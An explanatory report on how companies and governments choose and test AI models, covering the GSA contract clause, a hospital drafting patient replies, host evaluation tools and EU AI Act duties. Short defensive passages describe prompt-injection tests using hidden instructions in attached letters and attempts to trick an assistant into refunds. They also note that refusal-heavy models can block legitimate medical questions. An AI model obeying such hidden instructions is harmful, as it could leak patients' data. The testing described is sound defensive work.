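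Many large companies seem to choose a supplier before they compare models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% preferred it, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. The firm invests in OpenAI, and the executives were not a random sample. If the finding is roughly right, Microsoft's safety scores may affect which model a Foundry customer picks, but they probably have little effect on which cloud a company uses.

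A City of Amsterdam study, *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), examined how people read the scores by interviewing 18 of the city's data scientists, managers, policymakers and other staff. Even the technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and struggled to say what a number meant for their own project. They also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top model, even if another would work equally well and suit the city better in other ways. These are expectations rather than records of purchases, but they suggest that a ranking can influence people who don't understand it.

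The city's priorities also differed from those behind Microsoft's ranking. An advisory board of nine experts put energy use and social bias first, followed by factual accuracy. It considered the handling of violent or harmful language less urgent. In a separate survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot cared most about quality and accuracy.

Some people who choose models may never look at a leaderboard. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. Seven said they relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about language model leaderboards. The sample is tiny and includes no corporate buyers, but purchasing managers are unlikely to know more about leaderboards than computer scientists do.

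Microsoft could measure the effect of its ranking by hiding it from a random half of Foundry customers and comparing which models the two groups deploy. It is not known to have published such an experiment.

### The US government's contract clause

A buyer cannot observe how a developer trained a model. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how buyers can instead judge a model by "signals", which are benchmarks and model cards (short documents describing a model), and screen it with their own tests. A contract adds a third protection because the seller can promise to allow those tests and report later changes.

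The most detailed recent example is a clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. GSA published a revised draft in June and accepted public comments until 3 August (Federal Register, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

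GSA issued the final version of its AI contract clause as a "class deviation", which lets it use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product with one as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

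*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the rules on testing and change in detail. Together, the three accounts cover most of what a buyer must establish.

| What the buyer needs to establish | What the clause provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates in the intended use and language | The agency may run its own automated benchmarks on the system its staff use | The agency needs its own test questions |
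| Resistance to malicious instructions | The agency may assess the model's safety | The agency has to decide to test for this |
| Data retention | The contractor permanently deletes government data at the end of the contract, including backups and fine-tuned weights, and documents the deletion | The agency can agree to other arrangements in writing |
| Version control | Before replacing a model, the contractor offers access to its successor for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | The contractor need only make "reasonable efforts" |
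| Incident reporting | The contractor reports harmful changes within 7 days of identifying them, and material violations of the clause within 72 hours | A report may come after the harm |
| Liability | The contractor can owe the costs of shutting the system down if the agency ends the contract for cause | 25% of the value of the affected order |
| Audit evidence | For agents, the contractor supplies a summary of recorded actions, sources and human access | Only what the system records |

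The right to test is the most valuable of these for safety. The agency can test the system with the same filters and instructions its users have, whereas a host's leaderboard shows results from tests run under the host's conditions. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools needed for testing. The agency may also suspend use of the model at any time, so it can act on a bad result.

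The clause leaves some of the criteria vague. Agencies may assess models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Contractors can't prepare for a test with unclear criteria, and an official could use one to reject a model for political reasons.

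The rules on replacing models are also weaker when the contractor does not control the model. If another company retires it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must then use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor. This exception probably matters to any agency whose supplier builds on another firm's model from a cloud catalogue.

An agency can have little time to replace a model that is being retired. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. If a contractor took a week to pass on the notice and the agency then tested the successor for 30 days, the agency would have 24 days left to approve the new model and switch. If the successor failed, the agency would also have to find and test another model in those 24 days.

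Even these periods were a concession to industry. They were already in the June draft, and the law firm PilieroMazza described them as "far less burdensome" than the previous version. A private company usually has less bargaining power than the federal government. The retailer with the customer-service assistant buys on standard terms and probably can't negotiate any of this. It can still check a model's retirement date before building on that model, and leave automatic updates off where the host allows it.

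### A hospital choosing a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft replies to patients' messages. Patients write in English and Spanish about appointments, test results, medicines and symptoms, and some attach letters from other clinics. A nurse or doctor reads each draft, corrects it and sends it.

The hospital could use published benchmarks to make a shortlist. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) surveys medical leaderboards and proposes a structured way to do this. For banks, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a research paper rather than official guidance, ranks models separately for different areas of banking and finds that the order changes substantially between them. If a model does well on IT management but badly on regulation and compliance, the bank can commission extra compliance tests. The paper treats shared benchmarks as a first filter and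 warns that developers may supply selective results.

After making a shortlist, the hospital would have at least a dozen questions.

| Question | Best source of an answer |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse openly harmful requests? | Leaderboard |
| Which languages does the developer support? | Developer's documents |
| Which uses does the developer advise against? | Developer's documents |
| When will this version retire? | Developer's or host's documents |
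| Who can see patients' messages, and how long does anyone keep them? | Host's documents and the contract |
| Who pays if a wrong reply injures a patient? | Contract, with legal advice |
| How often does a draft contain a medical error? | Local test |
| Are the Spanish drafts as accurate as the English ones? | Local test |
| Does the model recognise an emergency? | Local test |
| Do the filters block legitimate messages about sex or suicide? | Local test |
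| Does the model obey instructions hidden in an attached letter? | Local test |
| Do staff notice the model's mistakes? | Local test |

Microsoft's leaderboard covers only the first question, one of the least important here. Patients rarely ask for malware, and staff would see the draft before it went out. A model that ranks well because it refuses often could be a worse choice, since patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and sexually transmitted infections. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which making a model safer sometimes made it less accurate.

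The developer's documents may list Spanish as a supported language without giving an error rate for medical Spanish. Samson and colleagues note that results in English do not transfer reliably to other languages, and that many benchmarks in those languages are translations that introduce mistakes. The hospital therefore needs to test the model on real Spanish messages and have Spanish-speaking staff judge the replies.

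Procurement should also check whether the model admits when it does not know something. Amsterdam's advisers said they would accept a model that failed to answer as long as it was honest about its limits. When the city tested more than 30 models, the most accurate ones were not necessarily the most honest. If a patient asks whether a new tablet is safe with an old one that is missing from the record, the best draft reply tells the patient that a nurse will check. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give that reply no credit.

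The hospital can test whether the model follows hidden instructions by adding a harmless one to a sample letter, such as an order to end the reply with the word "pineapple". If the word appears in the draft, the model has followed the instruction. A real attacker could try to make the model reveal another patient's details. The hospital can reduce this danger by giving the model only the records of the patient who wrote the letter.

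The last question is how many of the model's errors staff will catch. Suppose 4% of drafts contain a serious error and staff catch three-quarters of them. If the hospital sends 1,000 replies a week, ten with serious errors will reach patients. If staff get used to good drafts and catch only half, that number will rise to twenty, even though the model has not changed. The hospital could measure the catch rate in a trial by putting known errors into drafts for invented patients and counting how many the staff correct.

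### The testing tools that hosts sell

Microsoft's April 2026 documentation for Foundry's testing tool lists checks for malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails, so the hospital could use the tool to supplement its "pineapple" test. The hospital would need to check medical accuracy another way, because these safety tests look for harmful content, jailbreaks and copyrighted text.

Some of the tool's definitions are also a poor fit for a hospital. Microsoft's definition of sexual content includes language about genitals and pregnancy, so the grader (the copy of GPT-4o that labels the replies) might flag a correct reply about prostate surgery or morning sickness. Microsoft suggests that buyers consider adjusting the severity threshold for their field, but the hospital would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies to choose a sensible one.

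To check the grader, Microsoft had both people and the grader rate 500 English texts for each type of harmful content, using a severity scale from 0 to 7. Each text was a single exchange. Microsoft then counted how often the two ratings were identical, within one level of each other, or within two.

Agreement was closer by all three measures on self-harm and sexual content than on violence and hate. Microsoft called the first two rates "high" but published no figures, so the word is hard to interpret. On an eight-level scale, two ratings chosen at random would be within two levels of each other 53% of the time, and identical 12.5% of the time. If most of the texts were harmless, even a poor grader could often agree with people by rating nearly everything 0 or 1.

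The people and the grader also followed somewhat different guidelines, especially for hate, so some of the disagreement may come from the guidelines rather than the grader's mistakes. The comparison provides no evidence about the grader's accuracy in Spanish or in long conversations. Microsoft warns that the grader may sometimes rate severely violent content as "low" or "very low", and provides a column where human reviewers can mark a rating as wrong.

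The tool does make it easier to keep evidence. A buyer can share its results in Foundry with an auditor or compliance team, which is more useful than a statement that the model ranked near the top.

Amazon and Google sell similar tools. Amazon's include the Bedrock evaluations that AWS recommended for DeepSeek R1. Google Cloud's evaluation service can use a model to grade answers against the buyer's own criteria, or to pick the better of two answers. Writing its own criteria suits the hospital better than using a fixed list of harms, because its nurses could define what counts as a dangerous reply. The nurses would still need to check that the grading model applied their definition correctly.

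Buyers should keep a copy of their test questions outside any supplier's tool. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its model-testing tool, the Evals dashboard, to shut down on 30 November, the same day Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire. A company that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

### A minimum test for a small buyer

For a small buyer, the main cost of testing a model is the time people spend reading the answers. Suppose the hospital tests one model on 300 anonymised past messages. If each message and its reply together use 2,000 tokens, and the model costs $10 per million tokens, generating the drafts costs $6. If a nurse takes three minutes to judge each draft, at $60 an hour, the judging costs $900. Testing a second model would double both figures. Collecting and anonymising the messages would add to the cost of the first test, but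 the hospital could reuse them.

A test of this size can reveal a bad model but cannot prove that a model is safe. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, 300 drafts would contain none with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect result gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%. At 1,000 replies a week, that could still mean nearly ten serious errors in each week's drafts. With only 100 messages, a perfect result would not rule out a rate of nearly 3%.

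Small tests also don't reliably distinguish similar models. If one model made 6 serious errors in 300 drafts and another made 12, the gap could easily be due to chance. The hospital could then reasonably choose the cheaper model, or the one whose developer gives longer notice before retiring a version.

If one message in 200 describes an emergency, a random sample of 300 will probably contain only one or two. The hospital should therefore add several dozen messages about emergencies such as chest pain, overdoses and allergic reactions, including some from patients who don't realise how serious the problem is. It should report those results separately, because including the added messages would distort the overall error rate.

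A useful minimum test for the hospital would have five parts:

- several hundred real messages, in the languages patients use
- a few dozen emergencies and hidden instructions
- a written definition of a serious error, agreed before anyone sees the drafts
- human judgement of every draft, without the model's name on it
- a saved record of the model version, settings, drafts and verdicts

The hospital should run the test through the endpoint it plans to use, with its own instructions and filters, and repeat it whenever any of these changes. To save money, it could start each repeat with all the emergency messages and 100 randomly chosen ordinary ones, and run the full test only if the results get worse.

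The retailer can manage with less testing because its mistakes usually do less harm. It could test its assistant on a hundred past messages and twenty attempts to trick it into issuing a refund or revealing an address, which would take one person about a day. It can also limit the damage with ordinary software that works however the model behaves, for example by sending any refund above $50 to a member of staff.

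Small buyers could also share the work. Amsterdam publishes its results for more than 30 models, along with the code, so that other Dutch public bodies can use them. The city shows accuracy and honesty on a scale of one to five because its staff found raw scores hard to interpret. To reduce the computing needed, Samson and colleagues used sets of 100 selected questions in place of much larger benchmarks. A group of small hospitals could similarly pool anonymised messages and pay a few clinicians to judge the drafts. Each hospital would then need to run only a short test of its own instructions, filters and access to records.

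## What the EU AI Act requires of developers, hosts and buyers

The EU AI Act makes developers responsible for evaluating the most capable models, but it does not require cloud platforms to test the models they sell. A company that uses AI in the European Union may have to show a regulator that its product meets the Act, and a safety leaderboard will help only a little. Most of a buyer's duties depend on what it uses the model for, and the most demanding ones start in December 2027 or August 2028.

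The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed some rules and rewrote others. It took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's full text. Companies outside the EU must comply if they put a model on the EU market, so the Act covers Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft.

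### Which role a host has

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A developer trains a model, and somebody then uses it to build a system, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Only one of the roles below applies to models.

| Role | Meaning in the Act | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name | Models and systems |
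| Downstream provider | Builds a general-purpose model into an AI system | Systems |
| Distributor | Makes a system available in the EU without being its provider or importer | Systems |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, other than privately | Systems |

A model's provider is normally its developer. If the retailer with the customer-service assistant serves customers in the EU, it is both a downstream provider, because it builds the assistant and offers it under its own name, and a deployer, because it uses the assistant in its business.

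A host is the provider of any model it develops itself, as Google is of Gemini. Its role is less clear when it sells another firm's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closest to an answer. In their example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is still the provider. Offering a model in the EU for the first time through a cloud service also counts as putting it on the market, so a developer cannot escape its duties by selling only through Azure or Bedrock. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

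The Act's definition of a distributor mentions only AI systems, not models, although a host that resells models otherwise looks like one. Article 24, which sets out distributors' duties, covers only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Before selling one, a distributor must check that it comes with the right documents and carries the CE marking, which is the provider's indication that the system meets the rules. The distributor does not have to test the system, but if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must not sell it until the problem is fixed.

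Article 24 therefore does not apply to the models in Foundry, Bedrock or Model Garden, so Microsoft had no duty as a distributor to withdraw Grok after finding it "less safe" than other models. The article could apply to a finished product. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, is a system, so AWS is probably a distributor when it sells the product in its Marketplace. But AWS would have duties under Article 24 only if the product counted as high-risk.

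It is unclear when a hosted model becomes an AI system. A Foundry endpoint combines a model with filters and, for some versions of Grok, instructions written by Microsoft. A regulator could treat that combination as a model with a few added components or as a simple AI system. If it is a system, Microsoft may be its provider.

A buyer can also become a model's provider by accident. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU and a company still builds the model into a product it sells there, the European Commission considers that company the model's provider. The company would then have a developer's duties for a model it did not train, so a buyer should check the licence for such an exclusion before building on a model.

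### What developers must test and document

The Act's duties for models apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much computation, so the duties cover many small models too.

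Article 53 requires the developer to write two sets of documents and keep them up to date. One set, for the authorities, describes how the developer trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. The developer must hand it over if asked by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The other set is for downstream providers such as the retailer, and the developer must offer it without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what it includes:

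- the tasks the developer intends the model for, and its rules of use
- technical details, such as the model's design and the kinds of input it accepts
- what a company needs to build the model into a product
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer selected it

Evaluation results are not on this list. However, Article 53 requires the documents to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a developer could hardly leave out a serious weakness it knew about. But the developer seems free to describe the weakness in words and give the attack success rate only to the AI Office.

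Developers of open-source models do not have to write either set of documents, unless the model is among the most capable. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A model does not qualify if its licence requires special permission above a certain number of users, or if people can get it only by paying for access to the developer's own platform. If anyone can download the model, the developer probably keeps the exemption even when a cloud company charges for running it, though the Commission does not discuss that case.

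Under the EU AI Act, a company that picks a small open-source model from a catalogue may have no legal right to any documentation about the model's limits, so a host's test results are most useful for these models.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models. Systemic risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. One such risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

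The developer of a model classed as posing systemic risks must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It cannot avoid this classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission treats a well-protected model as still posing systemic risks.

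These duties last as long as the model does. The Commission treats all versions that a developer makes from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model, whose risks the developer must keep assessing. A new version can behave very differently, as Weidener and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7. The Act deals with such changes through this continuous assessment, but it does not require the developer to send buyers a new score for each version.

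### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or who should run them. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, released in July 2025, gives more detail. Expert groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission expects to matter only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects those companies to test their models.

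A developer that signs the chapter must send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the report describes the model's systemic risks, how the developer analysed them and what it did to reduce them. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days after a serious security breach.

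The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can go without them if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Both exemptions could be broad. The comparison with another model relies partly on benchmark results, and two models can look equally safe on a saturated benchmark even when one is much easier to attack. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that the field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first. It said the AI Office would work on a common approach if necessary.

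A host would be a poor choice as the independent evaluator of a model it sells. The Act requires notified bodies, which check some high-risk systems before they go on sale, to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system and of the provider's competitors. Microsoft would fail the last two requirements for Grok, because it earns money from the model and sells others that compete with it. The rule does not apply to evaluations of general-purpose models, and the Code's requirement of independence may be looser, but the AI Office still seems unlikely to accept Microsoft's red teaming of Grok as xAI's outside evaluation.

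Signing the Code does not prove that a developer obeys the law. The Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a "presumption of conformity", under which the authorities assume that a company complies unless somebody shows otherwise. Only official European standards can create that presumption, and only for the duties they cover. Signing still helps a developer, because the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and may reduce a fine for a company that did. Developers that don't sign must explain how else they comply, and can expect more questions and requests for access to their models.

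### What the buyer's use changes

The retailer's assistant is probably not high-risk. Since August 2026 it has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The retailer must also take some steps to help its staff understand AI, though the amended Act doesn't specify how well they must understand it. Neither duty requires a safety test.

Image products can face a stricter duty. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if people can easily make such images with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A company that builds an image tool on a catalogue model therefore has to know how easily users can get past its safeguards. Microsoft's safety leaderboard covers only text models,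 so it has no data on this.

The retailer could face much heavier duties if it used the same language model in recruitment, depending on the task. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes examples from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. A tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts would not be high-risk. One that writes a job description from requirements chosen by a person could be exempt, but one that also decides the requirements would be high-risk. A tool that ranks applicants would also be high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision.

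If the retailer built the ranking tool, it would be the tool's provider. It would have to document the tool, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database before using it. The retailer could not pass these duties to Microsoft or the model's developer, because the duties cover the whole tool, including the retailer's own instructions and data.

Article 25 can make a buyer the provider of a high-risk system if the buyer changes what a product is used for. If the retailer buys a finished chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and then uses it to rank job applicants, the retailer becomes the provider. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, explain the product's known limitations and ways of failing, and give the retailer access for testing. The maker can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into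 a high-risk system, and many companies will probably do so.

The same article requires companies that build high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. The Digital Omnibus added suppliers of an "AI model" to this rule, which already covered suppliers of tools and services. The wording seems broad enough to include a cloud host. The rule exempts open-source components other than general-purpose models. For a buyer with a high-risk use, this agreement could be the best way to get evaluation results that Article 53 does not guarantee. The Act does not specify how much testing access is enough, so a small company may have to accept whatever a large host offers.

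Article 26 sets the duties of deployers, which apply to high-risk systems even if somebody else built them. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give competent, trained people the authority to oversee the system
- make sure that any data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk covered by the Act
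- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell workers and, for many decisions, the people affected that it is using the system

A deployer's main task under the Act is to monitor the AI system once it is in use, and a benchmark score from before the purchase cannot replace this. The deployer does not have to run a benchmark before it starts using the system.

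### Dates and enforcement

The Act's rules start at different times. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; the rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
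| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual images without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Articles 24 to 26 have been delayed. A host that sells high-risk systems does not yet have a distributor's duties under the Act, and a company that ranks applicants with AI does not yet have to follow Article 26. When these articles take effect, systems already in use will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

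The hospital that wants a model to draft replies to patients may have to wait longest for a clear answer on what the Act requires. The high-risk rules could apply from August 2028 if its tool counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but they may not apply if the tool only helps staff with correspondence.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them itself, require changes and order recalls. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for developers with a turnover below €500 million, while a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

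These powers are four months old, and the Commission has promised to use them in stages, starting with informal cooperation. Hosts and buyers therefore still depend mainly on the guidelines to know how the Commission will apply the rules. A downstream provider can complain to the AI Office if a developer does not give it the documentation it is owed, which gives the retailer some leverage against a much larger company. National authorities supervise most systems that buyers build, while the AI Office supervises many systems built by the model's own developer.

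The extra time for older models covers every version built from the same pre-training run, so it may last longer than buyers expect. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, just before the duties began. If it built Grok 4.1 from the same pre-training run, it may have until August 2027 to comply for both. A buyer cannot tell from the version number or launch date which deadline applies.

### Three cases from Microsoft's catalogue

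Claude is the simplest case. Anthropic develops the model, sells it under its own name and operates it on Azure, so Anthropic is the provider. Its most capable models very likely count as having systemic risk, because the Act defines that class by comparing models with the most advanced ones available. Anthropic must therefore evaluate them. A Foundry customer who builds a product on Claude is also entitled to Anthropic's documentation.

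Microsoft is probably neither the provider nor a distributor of Claude, since it lists another company's model. Microsoft said in April 2026 that it had not evaluated Claude, and nothing in the Act appears to have required it to. Its position is unsettled when a customer builds a high-risk system on Claude. Because Microsoft supplies hosting and access for that system, the customer could argue from December 2027 that Microsoft, as well as Anthropic, must sign an agreement under Article 25.

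Microsoft sells Grok 4.1 Fast under its own product terms, adds a safety prompt that customers cannot remove, and requires them to use filters. xAI still developed the model, which carries the Grok name, so xAI is very likely its provider.

Microsoft could take over that role only by changing the model enough. The European Commission asks whether a change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the company used more than a third as much computing power as went into training the original. Microsoft used none, because adding a safety prompt involves no training. The one-third rule is only indicative, but the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the argument that a very effective prompt significantly changes the systemic risk is weak.

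A stronger argument is that Microsoft has built a system, because it sells the model, prompt and filters as a package that customers can't completely take apart. If a court agreed, Microsoft might be the provider of that system. But the Act also requires a provider to supply the system under its own name or trademark, and it is unclear whether selling Grok in Microsoft Foundry meets that requirement.

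Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude those uses, according to Mayer Brown. A host that counts as the provider of a general-purpose endpoint could then have to meet the high-risk rules for the whole endpoint. Its simplest protection would be to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of sale. A customer who wanted to rank applicants would then have no host willing to support that use, so the final guidelines could affect which models such customers can buy.

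MAI-DS-R1 raises the question of how the Act treats retrained models. Microsoft trained DeepSeek R1 further to answer questions that the original avoided and to produce less harmful content, then released the result under a new name in April 2025.

The one-third rule suggests that DeepSeek's duties did not pass to Microsoft. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. MAI-DS-R1 has as many parameters as R1, so to reach the threshold Microsoft would have needed about a third as much text as DeepSeek used. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, a third of which is nearly 5 trillion. Even a large safety retraining effort with a billion tokens would use only about one five-thousandth of that.

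But the Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, and Microsoft arguably did both. The Commission's rule is easy to check and protects the many companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, but a little training can change a model's safety a great deal. Microsoft retrained R1 because it expected a little extra training to make a difference. A company that removed a model's refusals with equally little training would also stay well below the one-third threshold. The general test of a "significant change" might still apply, but nobody knows how a court would weigh that test against the threshold.

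Whether Microsoft counts as the provider of MAI-DS-R1 makes little practical difference. If it does, it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data, and the open-source exemption could remove most of that duty. It would also have until August 2027 to comply, because the model came out before the duties began. The same question applies to Microsoft's newer Decision-1.1, which is built on Google's Gemma 4, but Microsoft would not get the extra time for that model.

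### How a leaderboard compares with the Act

Microsoft's safety ranking helps customers compare models, while the evaluations under Article 55 help a regulator decide whether a developer is controlling the most serious risks. The table compares the two on the points that matter to a buyer.

| | Act and Code, for models with systemic risk | Microsoft's safety leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society | Seven categories of harmful request, from malware to copyright; separate rankings for hate speech and hazardous knowledge |
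| Rigour | State-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Fixed public prompts, sent without attacks |
| Independence | Outside evaluators as well as the developer, with two exemptions | Tests by a company that sells the models and competes with some of them |
| Documentation | Report to the AI Office before sale; test results for the authorities | Public scores and method, but no model version, test date or settings |
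| Updating | Continuous assessment while the model is in use | New models and benchmarks over time, with no promise to repeat old tests |

The Act requires more than Microsoft's leaderboard provides on most rows of the table, but the evidence goes to the authorities rather than to buyers. A customer choosing between two models can look at Microsoft's scores today, but has no general right to see the reports that developers sent to the AI Office. The leaderboard can also cover models below the systemic-risk threshold, for which the Act requires no adversarial testing.

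A host could use the Act's documents to close part of the gap. Each catalogue page could show whether the developer has signed the Safety and Security chapter, whether an outside evaluator has tested the model, and where to find the documentation for downstream providers. The European Commission offers developers a standard form for much of this information, and signatories promise to keep their documentation current, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Copying these facts onto the page would take a host very little work.

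### What a buyer can prove with a score

A leaderboard score supports a narrow claim, such as that one model gave fewer harmful answers than another on Microsoft's test. A buyer can reasonably keep the score in its records to show that it compared models before choosing, and perhaps to explain why it added a filter or rejected a cheaper option. The buyer should save a dated copy of the page, because the ranking changes.

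The score does not show that the developer has met its duties under Article 55. Microsoft may have tested a different version, it used no attacks, and its test leaves out many systemic risks. The score also does not show that the buyer's product complies. The rules for high-risk systems apply to the finished system, so a recruitment tool can break them even if the model it uses has an excellent score.

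A bad result may matter more legally than a good one. From December 2027, a deployer of a high-risk system must act if it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act. Microsoft's warning that Grok was "less safe" than other models would probably not trigger this duty by itself, since the risk depends on how the model is used. But a company that read the warning and ran no checks of its own would find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to run any.

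For a high-risk use, a buyer needs the developer's documentation, a written agreement that includes access for testing, and test results from its own system. For example, if the retailer used a model from Foundry to rank job applicants, it would have to check whether equally qualified men and women got similar scores. HarmBench's 400 prompts don't measure this, but the retailer could test it by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name.
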